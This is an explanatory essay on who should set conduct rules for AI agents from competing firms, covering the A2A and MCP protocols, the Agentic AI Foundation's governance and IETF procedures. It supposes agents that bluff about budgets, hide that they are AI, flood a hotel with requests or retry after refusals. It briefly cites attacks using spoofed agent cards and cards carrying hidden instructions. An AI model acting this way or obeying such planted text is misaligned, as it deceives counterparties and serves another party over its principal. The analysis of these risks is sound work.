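# Who sets the behavioural conventions that autonomous agents from competing firms follow

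## What a behavioural convention between agents is, and who could set one

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps on behalf of a person or an organisation, its principal. Competing companies build such agents, which increasingly have to deal with one another and with businesses that use agents from other developers. A behavioural convention is a shared expectation about what an agent does in a recurring situation, which each agent follows largely because the others do. Drivers, for example, follow a convention when they keep to one side of the road. People disagree about who should set the equivalent conventions for agents, and the answer depends a good deal on what needs to be settled.

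A hotel booking illustrates the issues. A traveller asks an agent from one company to find a room for Friday. The agent contacts a hotel's booking agent, which a second company supplies. The hotel has two rooms left, one over the courtyard and one over a noisy street. The traveller's agent asks the hotel's agent to hold the courtyard room while it checks with the traveller. A few seconds later, a third company's agent, working for somebody else, asks for the same room.

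Several questions now arise about how the agents should behave, which are separate from how their messages are laid out. Must each agent say that it is an AI, and for whom it acts? Which of the two travellers' agents gives way? May an agent bluff about its principal's budget? If the hotel's agent refuses, must the traveller's agent accept the refusal, and how often may it try again? If the hotel's agent replies with an instruction, such as to cancel all other reservations first, should the traveller's agent carry it out?

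### What a message format leaves open

A message format is the agreed structure of what agents send one another. One widely supported example is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google began in April 2025 so that one agent could hand tasks to another. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* describes a case like the hotel one, in which an assistant plans a trip with the help of separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. It warns that without a common protocol each link would probably need its own custom engineering. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the protocol standardises an agent's public card (what it can do and how to reach it), the task, the message and the finished output. The rest stays hidden, so the traveller's agent cannot see the hotel agent's model, memory or plan.

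This settles little about conduct, including what an agent must disclose. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the message definitions, a message needs only an identifier, a role and some content. The role is "user" for whatever the requesting side sends and "agent" for whatever comes back. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the requesting side can be an ordinary application or an agent, acting for a person or for another system. So the traveller's agent can send a complete and correct message, labelled "user", without disclosing what it is or whom it serves. The hotel can demand credentials before it answers, but a valid login does not prove authority to commit somebody's money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that legally meaningful authority between the participants requires further arrangements on top of A2A.

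The format does have a way to express refusal. A task can end in a "rejected" state, which in Google Cloud's definition means that the agent has decided not to perform it, and a rejected task accepts no further messages. In the sample client code that Ghumare walks through, however, the next message starts a new task, so the traveller's agent can keep asking every second. A2A does include some rules of conduct for failed deliveries. An agent sending notifications should give up on a slow receiver after 10 to 30 seconds, and should space out its retries. But those rules don't cover how long an agent should wait after a clear refusal.

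There is even less on who yields and who may bluff. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which builds on A2A, notes that the A2A specification does not itself define negotiation, conflict resolution or the search for consensus. An instruction from the other side, such as "cancel your other reservations", is sent as text whether the receiving agent treats it as a condition of sale, as advice or as an order.

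Researchers disagree about whether the format even secures mutual understanding. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) divides a protocol's work into three questions: whether the agents can talk, whether they speak the same language, and whether they understand each other's meaning. It credits A2A with a layer for each. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) denies that A2A has the third. In its example, a travel agent sends a booking agent a correctly structured request for a flight to New York, but nothing in the protocol checks that both attach the same meaning to "New York" or to booking a flight. This second view looks closer to the truth, since message content can be free text. The disagreement hardly matters in the hotel example, because two agents could understand each other perfectly and both still insist on the courtyard room.

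The philosopher David Lewis made a similar distinction for human speech in *Convention* (1969). A man who lies in Welsh is still using Welsh, though he violates its convention. Likewise, an agent that lies about its budget in valid A2A messages is still using A2A, though it violates a behavioural convention.

A protocol can still carry rules about behaviour, but somebody has to write them and get others to accept them. An A2A agent's card can list extensions and mark one as required, and anyone dealing with that agent must then comply with it. A hotel chain could in principle publish an extension that allows only one request an hour after a refusal. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found four official example extensions, including one for timestamps and one for tracing, and none that addresses governance.

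### What makes a rule a convention

Most philosophical work on conventions starts from Lewis, if only to disagree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his best-known definition. A regularity in how the members of a group act in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge in the group that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

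- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer all to follow on the same proviso.

The fourth condition makes a convention self-sustaining, because nobody wants to break it or wants anyone else to. The fifth makes it arbitrary, in that a different rule would also have worked. For software, "expects" and "prefers" can be shorthand for how its makers set it up to act.

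Critics have attacked nearly every clause. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when few people still send them, and that conventions concern what people should do as well as what they do. Her objection has some force for agents. A hotel that complains about an agent's fifth request in a minute is objecting to a breach, and it would still object if most agents behaved that way.

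Lewis started from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which placed situations of interdependent choice on a spectrum. At one end the parties' interests coincide completely, at the other they are completely opposed, and most situations fall between. Where a situation falls on that spectrum largely determines what it takes to get a rule followed, as three small tables show. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent named on the left, and the second is the payoff to the agent named along the top. The numbers are illustrative.

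### When any shared rule will do

Suppose the connection drops halfway through the booking and both sides want it back. If both try to reopen it, their attempts collide, and if both wait, it stays down. Either of two rules would solve the problem: the side that made the original request reconnects, or the side that received it does.

| | Hotel's agent: requester reconnects | Hotel's agent: receiver reconnects |
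|---|---|---|
| **Traveller's agent: requester reconnects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Traveller's agent: receiver reconnects** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is pure coordination, and Lewis gives a real example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The convention could equally have been for the person called to ring back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. Newcomers were told about the practice or picked it up, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended.

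Pure coordination needs only a signal. With these payoffs, an agent that is more than 50% confident that the other follows a given rule does best to follow it too. An announcement from either agent is normally enough, because neither gains by misreporting its plan or ignoring the other's. People sometimes coordinate without any announcement. The American Economic Association recounts that Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand, and many answered noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. Precedent can also create a focal point, by making the solution that worked last time stand out.

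Precedent can be ambiguous, which matters for agents from different makers. If I rang you yesterday and rang back when the line went dead, there are two ways to apply that precedent when you ring me today and the line goes dead again. I should ring back if the rule is "the same person rings back", but you should if it is "the original caller rings back". Lewis's answer was that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. That may hold for agents with similar training, but it is less safe to assume for agents that rival firms have trained separately. A published rule removes the doubt with little effort.

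### When the parties disagree about which rule

Suppose the two travellers' agents both want the courtyard room, and the hotel has no policy for choosing between them. The first agent asked earlier, for one night, and the second asked later, for a week. They could give priority to the earliest request or to the longest stay, with the other agent taking the street room. If both insist on the courtyard room, or both switch to the street room, the hotel's agent confirms neither booking and both travellers miss out.

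| | Second agent: earliest request wins | Second agent: longest stay wins |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: earliest request wins** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent: longest stay wins** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Each agent would rather follow the other's preferred rule than have no agreement, but announcing a rule is no longer enough to establish it, because each agent has a reason to announce the rule it prefers. If one agent could publicly and irrevocably commit to its preferred rule, the other would do best to follow it, so the agents would compete to commit first.

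The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that leaving the agents to guess works badly. If the second agent follows the earliest-request rule with probability *q*, the first expects 2*q* from following that rule and 1 − *q* from following the other. These are equal when *q* is 1/3. By the same reasoning, each agent follows its own favoured rule two times in three. They agree on the earliest-request rule with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and on the longest-stay rule with the same probability, so they fail to agree five times in nine. Each expects (2/9 × 2) + (2/9 × 1) = 2/3, which is less than the 1 it would get if both always followed the rule it disliked.

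If instead both look at a single coin toss and follow one rule on heads and the other on tails, they never clash, and each averages 1.5. A traffic light does much the same for drivers at a junction. The agents need something or someone to choose for them, which might be a coin, a published rule or an official. The hotel could choose for its own rooms, but then agents would face a different rule at every hotel, and this wouldn't help with encounters that take place on nobody's premises.

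Whoever chooses a convention doesn't need the power to punish anyone. Once everybody expects the longest-stay rule, the first agent yields because it gets a payoff of 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. Lewis noted that American drivers would keep to the right even without the highway patrol, and he called penalties that agree with the convention "superfluous".

The same encounter can also move from one table to another. If whoever calls back has to pay for the call, the Oberlin problem turns into this one, because each side still wants the line restored but would rather the other paid.

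### When each gains by breaking the rule

Suppose two travellers' agents are contacting a hotel's agent, which can answer only a limited number of requests at a time. The rule is that each sends one request and waits its turn. If both comply, both get a prompt answer. If only one floods the hotel with hundreds of copies of its request, it gets to the front and the other is shut out. If both flood the hotel, both wait a long time.

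| | Second agent waits its turn | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent waits its turn** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first agent does better by flooding whether the second waits (5 against 3) or floods (1 against 0). The second agent faces the same choice, so both flood and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had waited. Announcing the rule or having an authority select it does not change this, because everyone already agrees on which rule is best. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, raise this possibility as a hypothetical and report no test of it: a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may break down among many, as they learn to get in first by flooding the channel.

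The rule still needs enforcement. A penalty of more than 2 for every breach would make waiting the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the hotel catches only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. The penalty can be a fine, a lost account or a block on the agent's access. The other party can also impose a penalty by ceasing to cooperate. The economist Robert Sugden argues that a practice of cooperating for as long as the other side does can become established among people who deal with each other repeatedly, with no outside authority. For that to work between agents, each has to recognise the other when they meet again, so a rule on retries may depend on a rule about identification.

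A rule against flooding is not a convention by Lewis's definition, since an agent would gain by breaking it while others complied. Sugden and several other philosophers reject that restriction. Their broader usage is more practical for agents, because many of the questions at the hotel involve a temptation to break the rule. An agent gains most from bluffing about its budget when the other side takes statements at face value, and from ignoring a refusal when other agents respect the refusals they receive. It has little reason to hide that it is an AI from a hotel that treats all callers alike, but plenty if the hotel offers humans a better price. The question about obeying the other side's instructions is partly different, since a firm can protect its own agent from harmful instructions without anyone's agreement. A shared sense of which requests are routine would still help, because an agent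 that treated every request as suspect would not give the passport number needed for a booking.

### Who could set the rules

Lee and colleagues argue that if nobody intervenes, independent agents will meet across the open internet through improvised channels, with no shared norms and no way to settle disputes. There are four broad candidates to change this.

The leading AI firms could write the rules into the protocols they publish and the agents they ship. Open standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most internet protocols, could draft them through a published process that outsiders can join. Governments could make them law, with penalties for breaking them. Conventions could also emerge from repeated dealings between agents without anyone setting them, as they have among AI agents in some small experiments.

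Two economic ideas help explain how a rule spreads, whichever route it takes. The first is the network effect, in which something becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Telephones are the standard example. Lewis's tradesmen are another, since each accepts gold, banknotes or goats according to what he thinks others will accept from him. Message formats also have network effects. Connecting every pair of agents separately takes 45 links for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred, whereas an agent that adopts a common format can reach everyone who already uses it. As more agents use a format, firms have more reason to adopt it, even if they think another is better designed.

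A de facto standard is a specification that most people use although nobody required it. It may start as one company's product or as one of several rival proposals, and spread as much because of timing or a large customer base as because of quality. Declared support is weaker evidence than actual use that a specification has become a de facto standard. Ghumare, writing for the foundation that houses A2A, says that more than 150 organisations support it, but this figure does not show how many of them run agents that use A2A to deal with outsiders, or how those agents behave when they do.

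Network effects support the reconnection rule and the priority rule, because an agent loses more by breaking them as more agents follow them. They don't support the rule against flooding, because an agent gains more by breaking that rule as more agents follow it. In the table above, an agent gains 1 by flooding when the other agent also floods, and 2 when the other waits.

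## The case for letting the leading firms write the protocols

The leading AI firms have a head start in setting rules for agents because they have already written the protocols in wide use. Their supporters think they are also the right people for the job, because a company that builds agents learns early what goes wrong when its agents deal with other systems, and it can try out a fix in its own products before asking others to adopt it. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams had, according to Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, in the press release that launched the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

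Supporters also argue that working code is a better basis for a standard than a committee's text, and the internet's history gives them some support. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, recount how TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries internet traffic, beat a rival called OSI in the 1980s and early 1990s. The European Community and large vendors such as IBM backed OSI, but OSI's designers worked through national delegations and aimed to finish the specifications before anyone had built the system. Their compromises were so complex that it was hard to get separate implementations to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were organising their own work by email over TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues criticise how the AI firms govern their protocols, but they accept that traditional standards processes risk losing to faster efforts led by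 industry. Still, publicly funded researchers developed TCP/IP, so the precedent is better evidence for building first than for corporate control.

One worry is that a company that owns a protocol will change it to suit its own products. The firms have responded by handing their protocols to a neutral foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) for this purpose in December 2025. The AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that when one vendor owns a basic component, everyone who builds on it has to accept that vendor's plans and release dates. The foundation also argues that A2A's supporters, who include direct competitors, will keep working together only if none of them controls the protocol's governance.

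### How MCP and A2A spread

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. To open a calendar or a database to agents, someone publishes a "server", a small program that presents the tool in a common format that any agent supporting MCP can use. OpenAI adopted MCP across its products from March 2025. When the AAIF launched on 9 December 2025, with MCP as one of its three founding projects, it counted more than 10,000 published servers, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the release, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. "Published" and "potential" servers are probably not the same thing, so the two counts don't give a growth rate, and neither measures how much agents use the servers.

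OpenAI adopted MCP about nine months before the neutral foundation, the AAIF, existed. This weakens the claim that rivals will only adopt a protocol that none of them controls, since OpenAI apparently valued a common format enough to accept one that a competitor still owned. Neutral governance may matter more for getting rivals to develop a protocol together. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits neutral governance for MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together and launched it on 26 January 2026. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and chairs the AAIF's board, so he is not a neutral judge. MCP Apps also launched only seven weeks after the foundation did and built on existing software, which makes the foundation's contribution hard to assess.

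Google gave up sole control of A2A much sooner, donating it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after publishing it. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. That August, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and on 17 August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the AAIF. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), having the two protocols in one place could give companies more freedom to choose between AI providers.

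The count of more than 150 supporters dates from April 2026, when the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported it. The AAIF's examples of use are more informative. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, which lets users start messages or calls through the assistant. These deployments are large, but they appear to involve partners that arranged the connection in advance, so they reveal little about how agents behave without such an arrangement.

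### One exchange over A2A

Tracing one request through A2A 1.0 shows how much of the agents' behaviour the protocol settles. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for absolute requirements, "should" for recommendations that a maker needs a good reason to ignore, and "may" for options. The table below applies these terms to the hotel booking, assuming the hotel's agent requires a deposit before holding the courtyard room.

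| Step | Required | Recommended | Left to the agent's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's agent reads the hotel agent's card | Name, description, version, address, capabilities and skills | Checking the card before using an optional feature | Whether to name the company behind the agent, and whether to sign the card |
| It sends a request | Encryption, the protocol version, and a check of the sender's credentials | Checking the hotel server's security certificate | Which login methods to accept, and what the message contains |
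| The hotel's agent opens a task | A unique task number, and updates in the order they happened | A limit on how often anyone can send requests | Whether to accept, how long to take, and whether to explain a refusal |
| It pauses for authorisation | A permission check on every operation; the pause itself grants no permission | Sending credentials separately from the task's messages | What a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
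| It returns the result | An identifier and at least one piece of content | Delivering the result as an "artifact" (a finished output) and not as a message | Whether the result is accurate, and how long an offer stands |

Only the side that receives requests publishes a card, so the hotel gets no equivalent description of the traveller's agent. If the hotel signs its card cryptographically, the traveller's agent can detect tampering. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature doesn't make the signer trustworthy, and that the agent reading the card must decide separately whether to give that organisation work. He also cites two attacks described by the security firm Palo Alto Networks. In one, a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. In the other, the card's description or examples contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads them. A2A lets each maker decide how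 much its agent relies on what a card says.

A less obvious gap in the request is that the message has no field for the skill it is meant to use, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. The hotel's agent has to work out from free text whether the traveller's agent wants a price, a hold or a firm booking. A rule such as "one hold per customer" is hard to apply automatically if software can't reliably tell which messages ask for a hold. AGNTCY sketches an extension that would let the sender declare the operation, but nobody has registered one. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service for agents, so it has a reason to stress what A2A lacks, but the specification's list of message fields confirms that this field is missing.

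Once the hotel's agent opens a task, the task is always in one of nine states. Two are active (submitted and working), two are pauses (waiting for more information or for authorisation), four are final (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected), and one is a technical placeholder. The specification sets strict rules for some moves between states, but only loose rules for the decisions behind them. An agent that tries to cancel a completed task gets a named error, for example, but the hotel's agent can reject the request without giving a reason, because the explanatory message is optional. If the traveller changes plans, the traveller's agent can ask to cancel a running task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

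When the hotel's agent asks for the deposit, it moves the task to the authorisation pause. The traveller's agent can provide the authorisation, negotiate or refuse. If it is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. A2A standardises that route, but the current draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves open what the permission covers, how long it is valid and how anyone revokes it. An agent must not assume that a credential it received during the pause also covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's maker, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that. So a traveller's approval of a €50 deposit doesn't automatically cover a later charge for breakfast, and someone outside A2A has to decide whether it does. The payment itself would need a separate protocol.

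Finally, the hotel's agent marks the task completed and returns an artifact, perhaps a line of text confirming that the hotel will hold the courtyard room until six o'clock. The agent reports this status itself, and nothing in the format verifies that the hotel set the room aside or prevents it from selling the room at five.

A2A's firm requirements therefore mostly cover matters where any shared rule would do, as with the reconnection problem. Both sides benefit from using the same version and list of states, and neither has much to gain by deviating. Where an agent could gain by misbehaving, the specification tends to recommend a defence for the other side, such as limiting the requests it receives to guard against flooding. Some firm requirements do govern conduct, however. The hotel's agent, for example, must not reveal that another guest's task exists to anyone who lacks permission to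 see it, which protects a third party. According to Bucknall and colleagues, MCP's specification also requires users' explicit consent to data access and operations, although it leaves developers to make sure that this happens.

MCP and A2A are thus good evidence that leading firms can get rivals to share a format quickly. They are much weaker evidence that those firms could settle which agent gives way or when an agent must stop asking, because the firms have not tried to do so in either protocol. The AAIF may try. In February 2026, Nalley reported that the AAIF's board had set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and one on agentic commerce, to send proposals to the board and the technical committee. If those proposals include rules of conduct, the membership of the two bodies will matter a great deal.

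### Who decides at the foundation

The AAIF sells membership in tiers, and the more expensive tiers carry more influence. It has eight platinum members, the most its charter allows: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues checked the charter and the membership list on 6 October 2026 and found the same eight companies and the same cap as at the launch.

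Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The gold members share one seat, and the silver and associate members have none. Each platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, where no other tier has a seat. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and members of every tier can join the working groups, but platinum and gold members chair them.

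The lower tiers have grown quickly. The AAIF's launch announcement listed 18 gold and 23 silver members. The foundation added 18 gold and 79 silver members in February, bringing the total to 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The 36 gold members, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase and Salesforce, then shared one board seat, which went to a vice-president of Shopify, and the 102 silver members had none. By 13 August the total had reached 247, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo had joined the gold tier.

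For the first three years, any platinum member that has contributed a project can also veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, an increase in the platinum cap, and the approval of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. They don't list Google, whose A2A came from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation.

MCP has its own leadership within the foundation. Two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority over the protocol and keep the role for life unless they give it up. Below them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions. Contributors can rise through the lower ranks on merit, but they can join the leadership only by invitation. Every current leader works for one of the eight platinum companies. One lead maintainer chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it.

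Some of this is normal for the Linux Foundation, which also charges for tiers of membership in its other funds. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with two of these: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes and other software for running large online services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a widely used machine-learning toolkit.

| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
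|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum seats on the board | One per member, with a cap of eight members | One per member, no cap | One per member, no cap |
| Gold seats on the board | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver seats on the board | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other seats on the board | None | Two committee chairs and two elected developers | One for associate members and one for the technical council |
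| Technical committee | One seat per platinum member | The board elects six members, user organisations two, project maintainers one, and the committee itself two | One seat per platinum member, one per three gold members, and one per project |
| Three-year veto for project contributors | Yes | No | No |

In February 2026, the AAIF's gold and silver members together had one board seat. The CNCF's formula would have given them six, against the platinum members' eight. The PyTorch Foundation's formula would have given them 15, enough to outvote the platinum members.

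The projects also differ in whether contributors can replace their leaders. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, like MCP, has a leader with no fixed term, but a super-majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP's rules give the community no way to remove a lead maintainer.

### The argument over legitimacy

Bucknall and colleagues object that many small design choices, each of which might seem harmless, together give a few companies and their employees control over MCP, which its own stewards describe as becoming critical infrastructure. They don't accuse anyone of abusing that control, but the lead maintainers could steer the protocol towards their employers' models, block a feature that would help a competitor, or decline a security measure that their employers found inconvenient. By comparison, randomly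 selected contributors choose the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a similar group can remove them.

The paper uses a distinction that political scientists developed for the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to a set of rules have a say in them, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve those people. MCP does reasonably well on some of this, since anyone can contribute and the work happens in public. But it does badly on accountability, and the AAIF's platinum cap and narrow board limit who has a say. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess the results.

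The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. Hardly anyone needs a vote on which agent reconnects after a dropped call, but the rule for who gets the courtyard room affects who benefits. Giving it to the earliest request would favour companies with the fastest infrastructure, while giving it to the longest stay would favour other companies and other travellers. The AAIF's eight platinum members include several of the largest sellers of AI models and cloud computing. A hotel could join at a lower tier, but the AAIF reserves no place for businesses that only use agents. The CNCF has a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it, and a similar body at the AAIF would give hotels at least a formal voice. A closed top tier of rivals may also raise questions under competition law.

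The firms' defenders can reply that a young protocol needs a few people in charge to keep it coherent. MCP's governance rules give this as the reason for limiting the number of core maintainers while the project grows. The argument is fair for a specification that thousands of developers want to extend in different directions. But only one of the arrangements, the AAIF's three-year start-up period, has an end date. Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance, so any loosening depends on their choosing to give up some of their own power. PyTorch's removal clause suggests that a project can have a single technical vision and still hold its leader to account.

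Another reply is that contributors who dislike MCP's direction can leave. Because MCP is open source, they can copy it and develop their own version, which is called forking. In theory, this threat discourages the leading firms from misusing their control. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that it works at MCP's present scale, because a fork would start without MCP's users, and many of the companies that might back it already support MCP through the AAIF. The network effects that make a common format valuable also make it hard to leave. IBM's decision to merge its protocol into A2A fits this pattern, though IBM may have just thought A2A was better. Forking is also little use to people who don't write protocols, such as the traveller and most hotels.

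Bucknall and colleagues raise the most interesting defence as an objection to their own conclusion. Concentrated control might make agents safer, because a small group can impose a security measure that a large, divided one would argue over for years. MCP's record so far gives this only modest support. Its official server registry, for example, has put off scanning servers' source code until a later version. A2A better illustrates how central control could work. Under version 0.3, the official software tolerated servers that mixed two styles of reply. In version 1.0, Ghumare reports, the same mixture produces an error as soon as the program runs. The maintainers thus turned advice into something close to a requirement for every developer who uses their software. The leading firms could introduce a rule of conduct in the same way, for instance by making their standard software wait an hour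 after a refusal before asking again. The delay would apply to developers who hadn't thought about the matter, but a company that profits from asking again could remove it.

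## The case for open standards bodies

A company that profits from asking a hotel again has little reason to write a rule against it. An open standards body could write the rules instead, with the company as one participant among many. The leading example of such a body is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

The main argument for an open standards body is that the people a rule affects can help to write it. A hotel chain or a privacy campaigner can join an IETF mailing list for free, and may notice problems that AI developers miss. One example is whether agents should identify themselves. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline may need proof that the agent is authorised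 to book, but it doesn't always need to know who authorised it. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, worries that identifiers for agents could let companies link one person's activities across many services.

A second argument is that written procedures protect people who lose a dispute. At the IETF, they can appeal and help remove the leaders, whereas MCP's contributors cannot remove a lead maintainer.

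Supporters also argue that open standards spread further. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF post by one of the organisers of its work on agents, argues that a standard with many contributors usually reaches far more people than one vendor's work. A2A's own dependence on IETF standards for web traffic and encryption supports this. But MCP and A2A have already spread well beyond one vendor's customers, so reach is now a weaker argument for moving the work to the IETF than participation or accountability.

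### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no members, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of companies or countries. Someone with an idea for a standard usually writes a draft and discusses it on a mailing list. They can then ask for a "birds of a feather" session, a public meeting to find out whether enough people agree on the problem and want to work on it. If enough do, the IETF's steering group can set up a working group with a charter defining its scope. The working group develops the text, anyone can comment on it, and the steering group decides whether to approve it.

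Chairs of IETF working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of holding votes. Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that a group reaches it by addressing every objection, though not necessarily accommodating each one. Suppose 100 people favour a design and five show that it would let strangers read hotel guests' bookings. The chair can't declare consensus just because the five are outnumbered. If the group examines the problem and finds a good reason to think the five are mistaken, it can go ahead without their agreement. A show of hands helps the chair judge opinion, but the chair must then confirm the result on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can object.

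This method suits questions with a technical answer better than questions about who benefits, because no engineering argument shows whether the courtyard room should go to the earliest request or the longest stay. In 2004, Ted Hardie, a long-standing participant, wrote an experimental procedure for groups that can't agree. Its options include letting a review team decide or choosing at random.

Anyone who thinks an IETF working group has treated them unfairly can appeal to its chair, then to the area director who supervises it, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. If they think the rules themselves are inadequate, they can then appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF.

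A nominating committee chooses most of the leaders. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have participated recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. No more than two of the ten can have the same main employer. The organisers announce in advance which public numbers, such as lottery results, will determine the draw, so that anyone can check it. Removing a leader early requires a petition signed by 20 eligible participants, with no more than two from one employer. A recall committee, also chosen by lot, then hears the case and can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

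### Who has the influence

These rules make it hard for one company to capture the leadership, but they don't give everybody equal influence. Writing drafts and following a mailing list can take months of work, which is easier for people whose employers pay for it. Remote participation helps, and the IETF (2026) counted 672 remote registrations out of 1,902 at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna. The anthropologist Corinne Cath argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that the IETF's abrasive style of debate also discourages many people who are formally welcome to take part.

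The IETF's main proposal on agents shows who has the time to take part. Nine people put their names to *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for a session on it, which Krishnan (2026) edited. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile and Nokia. The ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, helped write the main standard for setting up internet phone calls. Most came from companies that build or run networks. None gave an address at Anthropic or Google, which started MCP and A2A respectively, or at a business such as a hotel that would have to deal with other people's agents. Hotels had the right to join, but that is of limited use to a business that doesn't know about the discussion.

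### The session of 23 July 2026

The proposal grew out of an informal meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which about 125 people attended in person and roughly as many online. According to a summary by Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a draft charter by January 2026 listed three planned documents: a description of the overall framework, a protocol for long-running sessions, and a protocol for agents to carry out tasks together, probably based on A2A. In March, work already under way elsewhere was surveyed in a session listed in the Internet Society's guide to the IETF's Shenzhen meeting. By June, Krishnan's request no longer included a separate protocol for joint tasks, leaving the framework and the session protocol.

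The session protocol would track an interaction across several agents and kinds of media, so someone could pause it, resume it or cancel part of it. In the proponents' example, a traveller planning a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel booking without disturbing the flight. The protocol would help deliver that message, but it wouldn't settle whether the hotel had to accept the cancellation or return the deposit.

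The IETF recorded 368 attendees in Vienna, where the chairs asked for eight non-binding shows of hands. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results. Co-chair Orie Steele compiled these draft minutes with Anthropic's Claude from the note-takers' records, the chat and the slides.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
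| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

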